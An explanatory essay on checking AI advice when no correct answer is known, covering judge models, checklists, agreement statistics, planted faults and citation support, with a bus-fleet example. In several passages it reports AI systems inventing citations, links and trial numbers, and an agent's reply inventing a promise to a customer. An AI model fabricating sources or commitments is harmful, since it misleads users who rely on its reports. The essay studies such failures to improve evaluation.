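# Process-Based Checks on AI Recommendations When No Correct Answer Is Known

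## Advice that cannot be marked against an answer key

A process check tests how a person or an AI system arrived at a piece of advice. The checker might examine the sources behind the advice, the evidence the adviser found or missed, or the record of the work, and doesn't need to know the correct answer. Most tests of AI systems instead count how often a model's answers match ones the designers already have. Researchers call an independently established correct answer the ground truth. But people also ask AI systems which treatment to choose, which supplier to hire or whether a city should replace its buses, and nobody knows the correct answer to those questions when the advice arrives.

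Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much less accurate a grader is without the answer key. They took 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records, and had an open model answer each question under six set-ups. A judge model, meaning a language model that grades another system's output, then marked all 4,530 answers right or wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct verdict on 99.4% of them when it had the key and on 84.9% when it saw only the question and the answer. The lower figure overstates how well the judge did, because only 20.4% of the answers were right, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 79.6%. Adding the passages and query logs behind the answers raised the figure only to 86.1%. Many of the questions asked for a median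 or a count over a large body of papers, which can't be determined from eight passages, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller where a question rests on a few documents.

Evidence about the work helped in one part of the experiment, where the set-up let the model query the device database. Without the answer key, the judge accepted 46.6% of that set-up's wrong answers. The rate fell to 26.0% when the judge could also read the queries and their results, and to 0.8% when it had the key.

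### The parts of a recommendation

A recommendation is advice to choose one option over others. It rests on factual claims about the current situation, forecasts of what each option would lead to, and a weighting of those results against one another. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a medical case that was given to students. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition and has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. A recommendation to operate would rest on factual claims about his diagnosis and the death rate among past patients. It would also rest on forecasts that he himself has an 8% risk of dying from the operation and would live to about 70 if he survived it. The weighting would be a judgment that five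 more years without pain are worth the risk of dying at 55.

Decision theory combines the forecasts and the weighting in a sum called expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an option, o is one of its possible results, p(o | a) is the probability of that result if one takes the option, and u(o) is the result's utility, a number for how desirable it is. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey gave their subjects a scale on which a successful operation counts as 100 and death from surgery as 0. On that scale the operation is worth 0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 0 = 92, so it is the better choice if the patient rates ten more years with pain below 92. A man who finds the pain unbearable might rate them at 60, while another who minds it less and dreads an early death might rate them at 95. The two can agree on every fact and forecast and still choose differently without either making a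 mistake.

The parts also differ in how far anyone can check them. A reader can compare a factual claim with its source today, but can score a forecast only after the event, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether 8% was the right number. There is nothing to check a weighting against, though a reader can still ask whether the adviser stated it and whose weighting it is.

### Why the correct answer may be missing

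*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on questions with no known answer. The researchers started from about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and kept 500 that were at least two years old, had drawn many readers and had a verifiable answer in principle. The subjects range from mathematics to science fiction. Because there was no answer key, the researchers used language models to screen the candidate answers, and passing the screen only qualified an answer for human review. The best model as of August 2025 passed on 15% of the questions, and human reviewers found some correct answers among those.

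In other cases the answer exists but comes too late. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, gives the example of a company that approves a vendor and discovers fraud years later. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) notes that decades may pass before the relevant results of a treatment appear. By then, many things besides the treatment will have affected the patient.

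Waiting does not help when the missing evidence is about the option nobody took. Chen and colleagues give the example of bail. Once a court has detained a defendant, no one can observe what that person would have done if released. This matters for recommendations because they compare options. "Buy A, not B" can be wrong even if A turns out well, since B might have turned out better. Controlled studies address this by giving different options to comparable groups and measuring the average difference in outcomes, but a city that replaces its bus fleet once has no comparison group.

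The parties may also disagree about values, and then more data will not produce an answer key that all of them accept. Donabedian gives the example of treating congenital dislocation of the hip by fixing the joint in one position. This counted as good medicine for white patients, but it could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time seated on the floor or in the saddle. Even surgeons who knew exactly how the joint would heal could not tell whether they had done well until they asked how the patient needed to use it. According to *The quality of care* (1988), assessors also have to decide before they begin whether individual or social preferences define the best care.

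Chen and colleagues add two practical obstacles to getting an answer key. The first is expense. Three experts who each spent five hours on a research paper would give a highly reliable verdict on it, but doing this for every submission would be too expensive. The second is that an organisation may prefer not to track how well its human reviewers perform, even though it could. Money or permission would remove these obstacles, so it is worth asking about both before relying on process checks.

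### Output, process and outcome

An evaluator can examine the output, the process or the outcome. The output is the recommendation as the user receives it. The process is the searching, reading, calculating and reasoning that led to it. The outcome is what happens after someone follows the advice.

Medicine has worked with a similar division for sixty years. Donabedian sorted the ways of assessing care into structure, process and outcome. Structure covers buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and how the hospital is run. For an AI adviser, it would include the model, its search tools and the databases it can reach. Process covers what doctors do, such as whether they gathered enough information from the history, examination and tests, whether they could justify the diagnosis and therapy, and how competently they carried out the therapy. Outcome covers recovery, restored function and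 survival. Donabedian had no separate heading for output, and the justification of a therapy falls under process. Separating output from process is useful with AI systems, because the user often sees a finished text and none of the work behind it.

Donabedian thought that outcomes remain "the ultimate validators of the effectiveness and quality of medical care", and that estimates of quality from process are "less stable and less final". But outcomes depend on much besides the care, and an assessor cannot tell from poor results across a hospital which step went wrong. Studying process shows whether the doctor applied what is already known to be good medicine, which for some purposes is the more relevant question. Structure is easier to observe than process or outcome, but its connection with them is often poorly established. The argument over which to emphasize went on for years. *Measuring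 the Quality of Medical Care* (1979) described a growing controversy, in which Morehead complained of too much attention to outcomes and too little to process.

The case for judging process depends on someone already knowing what good practice looks like. A hospital can draw on earlier studies of which treatments work. For advice on a new kind of question, there may be no such studies, and evaluators would need evidence on whether good process leads to good outcomes.

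Even when a task has an answer key, an AI agent can follow a good process and get the wrong answer, or follow a worse one and get the right answer. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, asked AI agents for the total points scored in a certain Formula One race by drivers older than 28. They marked the final number separately from the work, which they checked against a list of twelve steps, such as looking up the race calendar and using a code tool for the addition. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini earned 97 points out of 100 for its process but gave the wrong total because it made a reasoning error when picking out the drivers. One running on GPT-4.1 earned 84 and gave the right total, although it skipped the code tool and did the sum unaided. This is a single task with models from 2025, so it can't be used to estimate how often process and output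 scores disagree.

### Good decisions with bad results

If a hundred men like the one in the example have the bypass operation, about eight will die from it, even if operating was the right choice for all of them. Anyone who grades decisions by their results will call those eight decisions bad, although they were the same as the other ninety-two. To test whether people grade this way, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students pairs of medical cases that differed only in outcome and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision to operate scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. This is outcome bias, in which the result changes the grade even though the grader already has everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Of eight students asked afterwards, seven said that outcomes should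 not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

Another of their cases can be checked with arithmetic. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. After a positive result the chance of cancer would be

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

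which is still below the threshold. The X-ray could not properly change the treatment, and since it carries a cost and a risk, the physician should not order it. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students gave the physician who skipped it −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. A physician who ordered the useless test got 16.8 and 11.2. So the students marked the right decision down for its bad result, and in both conditions they preferred the wrong one. A check on the reasoning would have caught the error before anyone knew whether the woman was ill.

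Someone judging a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On the same 60-point scale, taking the gamble scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Keeping the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have won.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The gap was larger than in 1988. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Most of these participants, unlike the students, said the outcome should count, so part of the gap may reflect a considered opinion about what "correct" means. But the 44 who said it should not count also rated successful decisions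 higher than unsuccessful ones (1.71 against 0.96).

Outcomes can still be evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad result is a fair clue when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. The results of many similar decisions are also informative, just as drawing many cards from an unfamiliar deck shows how common red cards are. An AI system that gives the same sort of advice thousands of times could build up such a record, but a user who asks it one large question sees only one outcome.

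### The test oracle problem

Software engineers have dealt with the same difficulty since the 1970s. To test a program, they run it on some input and look at what it does, and then they need a way to tell whether that behaviour was correct. They call any procedure that does this a test oracle, a term that William Howden introduced in 1978. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of research up to 2012, define an oracle D as a function that accepts or rejects a piece of observed behaviour a, and that may have no verdict on some behaviours. They compare it with an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which, they remark, nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. Two properties then describe how good D is:

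- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever it accepts is in fact correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

Process checks on advice are generally neither sound nor complete as tests of whether the recommended choice is good. For example, a check might pass a recommendation when all of its cited sources exist. This check is not sound, because bad advice can cite real documents, and it is not complete, because good advice can include a citation to a source that doesn't exist. It can still be useful, depending on its reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) and its validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure).

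Barr and colleagues describe four ways to judge a program's output without an answer key. Engineers may have a formal specification of what the program should do. They may derive a partial oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between outputs. For example, a tester may not know how many results a search engine should return, but does know that a narrower search should not return more. Engineers may also look only for obvious faults like crashes, or leave the verdict to people and try to reduce the work involved. Process checks on AI advice belong mostly with the derived oracles and the checks for obvious faults. Nie and colleagues apply the same logic in their screening models, which are meant to rule out false answers, not to prove that an answer is correct.

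The comparison with software is limited because the definition of the ideal oracle G assumes that there is only one, though it may be out of reach. When two people weigh the results of a decision differently, each has a different G, and a recommendation can be correct by one and wrong by the other.

### An example: electric or diesel buses

Suppose a city transport authority with 200 buses asks an AI system whether to buy battery-electric buses now or keep its diesel fleet for another five years. The system searches the web, reads some reports and returns a memo, with citations, that recommends buying now. The memo contains factual claims, such as the price of a bus and its range in winter, and forecasts of battery prices, fuel prices and repair costs. Its conclusion also depends on how much cleaner air is worth compared with the more frequent service that the same money could buy.

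Nobody knows the right answer today. Some of the costs will show up only after years of use, and the city will never see how the other choice would have gone. Council members who accept every figure in the memo may still vote differently, because some care most about air quality and others about fares.

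## What makes a check objective, and how to measure its errors

A council member who doubts the bus memo could ask whether it is well argued, or could open the report that the memo cites for the price of a bus and look for the figure. Two readers will often disagree about whether a memo is well argued, but rarely about whether a number appears on a page. An objective check meets four conditions:

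- The checker works from a fixed record, such as saved copies of the memo, its sources and the search log.
- The question is closed, meaning that it has a short list of possible answers, usually yes and no.
- The checker chooses the rule for each answer before seeing the output.
- A second party who applies the rule to the same record reaches the same verdict.

Even looking up a price can fall short of this. If the memo links to a live web page, the page may change between two readings. If nobody has decided whether a rounded price counts, one reader may accept "about a million dollars" where the source has $940,000, and another may not. A check can meet all four conditions and still be useless. Two people who count the memo's citations will get the same number, but that number is almost irrelevant to deciding which buses to buy.

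People agree far more on closed questions than on open ones. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators graded language models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They disagreed about whether a given step was present in only 11 of 240 cases, but when they rated how comprehensive the reasoning was, they agreed barely more than chance.

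### Code, judge models and experts

A program, a judge model or a human expert can run a check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, compared a program with several judge models on records from a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent must look up an order, read the refund policy, confirm that the customer is eligible, pay the refund and write a reply. Mohammadi made 300 copies of correct runs and planted one fault in each, with 50 copies for each of six fault types.

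The program applied eight written rules. It caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. No rule covered the other two types, one of which was an invented promise in the reply to the customer, so the program missed every fault of those types. A program like this gives the same result each time it runs, but it finds only the faults its rules cover.

A judge model can also read prose. An open model with 14 billion parameters, told to check each step, caught 86% of the faults, also without a false alarm. But it flagged only 9 of the 50 invented promises. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged all 100 correct runs as faulty. So even when a rule is written in advance, the verdict can depend on which language model applies it.

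Experts can notice flaws that nobody anticipated and judge whether an argument is sound. They are also slow and expensive, and they often disagree.

### Frozen checklists for unsolved questions

Much of what matters in a piece of advice is in prose, where simple rules in code are of little use. A judge model's verdicts become more objective if evaluators replace a general question about quality with a list of closed ones. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, did this for a benchmark of 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions. AI agents try to answer them with ten tools that search databases of papers, clinical trials and drugs, and there is no answer key. A language model drafts five to eight criteria for each question, and Jeong freezes the list before grading starts. The criteria come in four types:

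- *must_mention*: a key fact, mechanism or method that the answer should include.
- *must_acknowledge*: an uncertainty or gap that the answer should admit.
- *must_ground*: a claim that the answer should back with real evidence, such as a paper or a trial.
- *must_avoid*: something the answer should not do, such as settling an open question or inventing a citation.

Every criterion has to be specific enough for a yes or no. "Identifies AQP4 depolarization as a candidate mechanism" qualifies, and "Discusses the mechanism well" does not. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ of 1, 2 or 3. A judge model reads the answer and the agent's tool calls and gives a verdict vᵢ of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met). For *must_avoid*, 1 means that the answer avoided the fault. The score is the weighted average:

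score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

An answer that scores at least 0.5 counts as solving the question. One question is whether treatments aimed at the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The criteria and weights below are Jeong's, and the verdicts are for an imagined answer.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names better sleep or orexin-blocking drugs as possible treatments | must_mention | 3 | 1 | 3 |
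| Names the placement of the protein AQP4 as a target | must_mention | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Admits that no such therapy has entered trials for Alzheimer's | must_acknowledge | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Admits that better clearance may not be enough | must_acknowledge | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cites real preclinical evidence | must_ground | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not present the therapies as proven | must_avoid | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Does not invent trial results or citations | must_avoid | 2 | 1 | 2 |

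The answer earns 12 of 18 points, or 0.67, and counts as a solution although it cites no real evidence. Averaging lets an answer's strengths make up for serious faults. An answer that presented the therapies as proven but met every other criterion would still score 15 of 18, or 0.83. Evaluators who consider a fault disqualifying need a separate rule for it.

The frozen checklists made the two judge models agree with each other much more. The Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.35 when they scored answers on a few abstract qualities, and 0.82 when they used the checklists. A Spearman correlation compares how two judges rank the same answers, and is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

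Jeong did not measure agreement with human experts, so the 0.82 shows only that the judges apply the lists similarly. The lists could be wrong. If a trial of a glymphatic therapy has started since a language model wrote the criteria above, an answer could lose three points for correctly reporting it, and every judge would agree on the deduction.

### Correcting agreement for chance

For verdicts like pass and fail, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. This share can be high by luck when most items pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

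κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance if each judge kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two judges grade 100 memos, agree on 90 of them, and each pass 90. By chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the memos and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so pₑ is 0.82. Then

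κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Both judges pass 85 memos and both fail 5. Each judge also fails 5 memos that the other passes. When one judge fails a memo, the other agrees only half the time. If each judge had passed 50 memos instead of 90, the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of 0.80.

The two measures can diverge widely. When annotators rated the human rights cases on scales from 1 to 5, their scores were within one point of each other 87–91% of the time, but their alpha for comprehensiveness was only 0.09. Alpha is a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two raters. This divergence can happen when nearly all the scores fall in a narrow range.

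Totals can also hide disagreement about individual answers. Jeong had a judge model from another developer regrade 2,498 answers. No system's share of solved questions moved by more than 4.1 percentage points, but the two judges' agreement on whether each answer was "solved" had a kappa of 0.65. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in a total, so a stable total doesn't show that the verdict on any one answer is reliable.

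There is no natural threshold for a good kappa. Published bands, such as 0.61 to 0.80 for "substantial" agreement, are based on opinion. Kappa also tends to fall as one verdict becomes rare, so kappas from datasets with different pass rates are hard to compare.

### Judges that agree and are wrong

Agreement between judges measures reliability but not validity, because judges can share a preference that has nothing to do with quality. For example, two judges that both favour long memos could agree on every memo and still be no help in choosing buses.

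In the human rights study, three judge models agreed with one another on comprehensiveness much more than the human annotators did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33), so the judges shared a scoring pattern that the annotators did not. The low correlation is partly due to disagreement among the annotators. When three people agree this little, their average score is noisy, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it only moderately.

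Adding judges does not remove an error that they all share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judge models graded whether medical AI systems responded appropriately when a case lacked important details. On the 50 answers that clinicians also graded, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, so taking a majority vote would not correct the leniency. Requiring all four to approve an answer looked better, but 50 answers are too few to confirm this.

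Comparing a judge with people also requires choosing which people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated 0.43–0.61 with the three experts and 0.03–0.07 with the five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so they were not rating at random, yet a panel of three experts predicted those scores no better than the judge did. The two groups seem to have valued different things in a summary. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless readers know which humans it refers to.

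Judge models can do well on this kind of test. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared three judges with the combined verdicts of five experts. The kappas ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. The judges matched the experts exactly on 89% and 92% of items for two measures, but on only 66.7% for a five-level score, which is again consistent with the advantage of closed questions.

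### Planting mistakes

Experts can be wrong too, so evaluators also test a check on items whose faults they know for certain. It is easiest to get such items by making them. Programmers have long done this to find out how good their tests are, through a method called mutation testing. They make a small change to a working program, such as replacing "and" with "or", and run the tests on the changed version, or mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. The surviving mutants show what the tests miss, except where the change made no difference to how the program behaves.

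The city could do the same with its memo. Its staff could change the price of a bus, swap two citations or delete the sentence about range in winter, then see which altered memos the check rejects.

Catching planted faults is only half of the test, since a check that rejects everything catches them all. One of Mohammadi's judges saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, so this judge could not possibly detect them. It nevertheless flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, which looks like partial success. It had flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference:

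Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged)

On these faults, Δ was 0 for the judge that saw only the reply and 1, the highest possible value, for the same model told to check every step.

Testing a check with planted faults can lead to different conclusions than comparing it with human ratings. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that compares long research reports using 1,099 criteria that people had reviewed and frozen in advance. It matched the human preference on 69 of 80 pairs of reports (kappa 0.746). The researchers also tested it on 119 controlled revisions to reports, after people had confirmed how each revision affected quality. There it reached a macro-F1 of only 64.2%, a score that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (better, worse or tied). *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) likewise found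 that judges of software diagrams that did well on one kind of test did not necessarily do well on the other.

Spoiled responses that a checklist fails to penalize can help to repair it. In *Mubric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of responses, one of which people had preferred, to collect 201 ways of spoiling a response. For a new task, their system writes a checklist and a reference response, spoils the response in several ways and scores each version. If the score hardly drops, the system revises the checklist and keeps the revision only if it penalizes the defect better. On 703 tasks, the checklists gave the higher score to the preferred response only 57.27% of the time, though this was 7.48 points better than the best rival method.

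The main doubt about planted mistakes is whether they resemble real ones. Mohammadi added a rule to catch one of the fault types the program had missed. It caught all 50 planted cases and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs, which all followed the same script. But when a real agent did the work, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight rules had passed. The rule required a fixed order of steps, and an agent may have good reasons to work in another order. Evaluators should therefore base some of the faults they plant on mistakes that AI systems have actually made, and measure false alarms on real work.

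### Experts and hidden claims

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used planted mistakes to test human experts. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. AI systems searched the web and wrote long reports on questions the students proposed. Each expert then judged whether the literature supported sampled sentences, contradicted them or was inconclusive. A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. For most of these, the researchers took a sentence from a report and added an error, such as a reversed cause, a misattributed citation or a conclusion that went beyond its evidence. The rest were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source. The experts knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

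Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Because 120 of the claims contained planted errors, anyone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The experts' score therefore mostly measures how many planted errors they caught, which was between 64 and 87 of the 120, or 53% to 73%.

After working alone in the first round, the experts audited disputed labels in three more rounds, each with a better AI agent. The agent checked the same claims and submitted its evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The expert changed the label only if the agent had the stronger case. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, and finally 90.9%.

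The experts used their own judgment rather than simply copying the agent. In the first audit, they corrected their own mistake on 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing a correct agent, and kept a correct label despite a mistaken agent on 13.3%. A mistaken agent misled them on only 2.8%. They ended up more accurate than the agent, which was right on about 73% of the claims. On another 11.2%, both the expert and the agent were wrong, and the experts corrected none of these. Auditing disputes is unlikely to expose a mistake that both parties make. Some of the overall gain may also come from repetition, since the experts revisited the same claims in every round.

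Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* concludes from this work that ground truth has to become a process. It would be more exact to call the revised labels an improving estimate of the ground truth. The researchers know that the estimate improved because they could compare it with hidden claims whose answers were fixed. When the experts later saw how the researchers had made those claims, they agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

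### What a pass or a fail is worth

Once evaluators know a check's error rates, Bayes' theorem shows how far a verdict should change someone's mind. Suppose a council member thinks there is a 60% chance that the recommendation to buy electric buses is correct, meaning that it is the better choice given the city's priorities. A check passes 95% of correct recommendations and 70% of incorrect ones. If the memo passes,

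P(correct | pass) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 0.57 / 0.85 ≈ 67%

and if it fails,

P(correct | fail) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.03 / 0.15 = 20%

A pass raises the probability that a recommendation is correct by only seven percentage points, because incorrect recommendations pass nearly as often as correct ones. A fail lowers it by forty points, because an incorrect recommendation is six times as likely to fail as a correct one. A fail is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass, although 85% of the check's verdicts will be passes.

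How often runs are faulty matters as much as the judge's error rates. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but with a sample of that size, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs were faulty, just 55% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

The 95% and 70% in the example apply to correct and incorrect *recommendations*. Tests with planted mistakes usually measure something narrower, such as how often a check catches an invented citation, and a recommendation can be bad without containing one.

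### Do the error rates carry over to open questions?

Evaluators can measure how often a check passes correct and incorrect recommendations only in cases where they know which recommendations are correct. They then have to assume that the rates are the same in other cases. This assumption is reasonable for some checks, such as looking for a price in a cited report, because the task is the same whether or not anyone knows which bus is the better buy.

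The assumption is weaker for checks that need judgment. A judge model may spot a mistake on an answerable question because it learned the answer in training, which cannot happen with an open question. The experiments also leave out much of what a recommendation contains. Huang and colleagues told their experts to avoid questions that asked for predictions or opinions, so the 60.8% and 90.9% apply to factual claims, not to forecasts or the weighting of outcomes.

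AI systems may also fail in different ways on different questions. Jeong counted how often three agents answered without using any of their tools. On a broad set of unsolved questions, GLM-5.1 did so 21% of the time and DeepSeek-V4 31%. On a harder set, the figures were 65% and 62%, while Qwen3.6 stayed close to 20% on both sets. Error rates measured on the broad set would mostly reflect answers based on searches, so they would be a poor guide to a set where an agent gave most of its answers without searching.

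A modest change in the rates can matter. If the check in the example passed 90% of incorrect recommendations on open questions instead of 70%, a pass would raise the council member's confidence from 60% to only 61%, and a fail would lower it to 43% instead of 20%.

Planted mistakes reduce the problem because they don't require an answer to the main question. If the city's staff change a price in the memo, they know the new figure is wrong even though they don't know which buses to buy. They can then measure how often the check catches such changes in that memo and compare that with how often it flags the original. For forecasts, they could run the check on old recommendations about bus fleets whose costs are now known. The weighting of outcomes is harder to test. The staff can delete the memo's sentence on how to weigh cleaner air against more frequent service and see whether the check flags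 the gap, but they can't plant a wrong weighting when council members disagree about the right one.

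## Whether the cited sources support the advice

Suppose the bus memo contains the sentence "A new electric bus costs about $940,000", followed by a link. A reader can ask five questions about that citation, and answering them requires different kinds of evidence.

| Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Does the link open? | Code can request the page. |
| Is the page about the price of electric buses? | A judge model or a person has to read the page, though a keyword search gives a rough answer. |
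| Does the page support the exact claim? | A judge model or a person has to compare the sentence with the page. Code can do this only for exact quotations and figures. |
| Is the page right? | Someone needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a recent purchase contract. |
| Did the system take the figure from the page, or add the link afterwards? | Someone has to experiment on the system or examine how it works inside. |

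Source support, in the strict sense, covers only whether the cited page supports the exact claim. Code is much less reliable than reading for checking this, because a program can find "$940,000" on the page and miss that it is the price of a longer bus, or the price before a subsidy.

### Links that lead nowhere

A link can fail because someone took the page down or because a language model made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, told these cases apart using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a failed link as dead if the archive held a copy from any date, and as invented if it held none.

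One study tested links that ten commercial systems had produced for 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links failed and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. The research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of invented links (13.3%) and the most links per question (about 113). OpenAI's research mode had 10.1% failed links but only 3.5% invented ones, so most of its broken links had once worked. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier.

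Even this simple check can be wrong. It counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. Some websites refuse requests from programs but open normally for people, so Rao and colleagues did not count those refusals as failures. Jeong's first check of citations in answers to unsolved biomedical questions treated temporary refusals from a busy database as missing papers, which overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold. In the corrected audit, about 35 of 4,863 citations (0.7%) led to no real record. The rate may be lower than for web links because these agents could look up papers in biomedical databases. One of the three models still invented about 15% of its citations, and most of the invented ones were clinical trial registration numbers.

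Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them revise their answers. The share of broken links, initially between 4.9% and 16.0%, fell below 1% for all three. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were broken. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links. A model can pass the tool's test by replacing a dead link with any live page, so fewer broken links do not show that the pages better support the claims.

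### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually summarize source support with two numbers that Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined for search engines that write their own answers:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, out of all the statements that need a source.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

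Precision needs a rule for citations that support only part of a statement. Human annotators mark each citation as giving full, partial or no support. A partial citation counts only if all the statement's citations together support it fully and none of them does so alone. With T_full for the number of fully supporting citations, T_partial for the partial ones that count, and N for all citations,

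precision = (T_full + T_partial) / N

Here is an imagined five-sentence answer about the buses, with six citations to pages A to F.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new electric bus costs about $940,000. | A gives this price. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It can run 150 miles on a charge in summer and 100 in winter. | B gives only the summer range, and C only the winter range. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
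| It costs 40% less to maintain than a diesel bus. | D gives this figure. E mentions lower maintenance costs but has no figure. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Battery prices will fall by a third by 2031. | F describes a fall of a third over the past five years and has no forecast. | No | 0 of 1 |
| The city should buy electric buses now. | No citation | No | None |

Four of the six citations count, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a score called F1, which is high only when both are high:

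F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.60 / (0.67 + 0.60) ≈ 63%

Whether the last sentence belongs in the count is debatable. Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement about the external world, even an obvious one, but the last sentence is a recommendation, which also depends on how the city weighs the results. Without it, recall would be 3/4, or 75%. Either way, the recommendation counts for no more in the score than the statement about the price of a bus.

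A system can easily raise either precision or recall while lowering the other. If it attached every page on the web to every sentence, recall would be high and precision very low. If it deleted every citation except the one to page A, precision would be 100% and recall 20%.

Liu and colleagues audited four search engines in early 2023 and found average citation recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suggest that some systems copied closely from their sources, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant to the question. The four systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the two measures.

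### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested whether newer systems do better. They had 14 language models search the web and write cited reports, using research questions from two existing benchmarks. A program then split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations, without using a language model. Another program fetched the cited pages. Each pair of sentence and page then went through three tests, each with a score of 0 or 1:

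- *Link Works* is 1 if the page opens. Code decides this.
- *Relevant Content* is 1 if the page is on the same topic as the sentence. A judge model decides this.
- *Fact Check* is 1 if the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A judge model decides this too, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

For the 11 frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 100% on links, 93.7% on relevance and 47.7% on support. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support score, at 76.8%. A reader who checks only that a few links lead to relevant pages therefore learns little about whether those pages support the claims.

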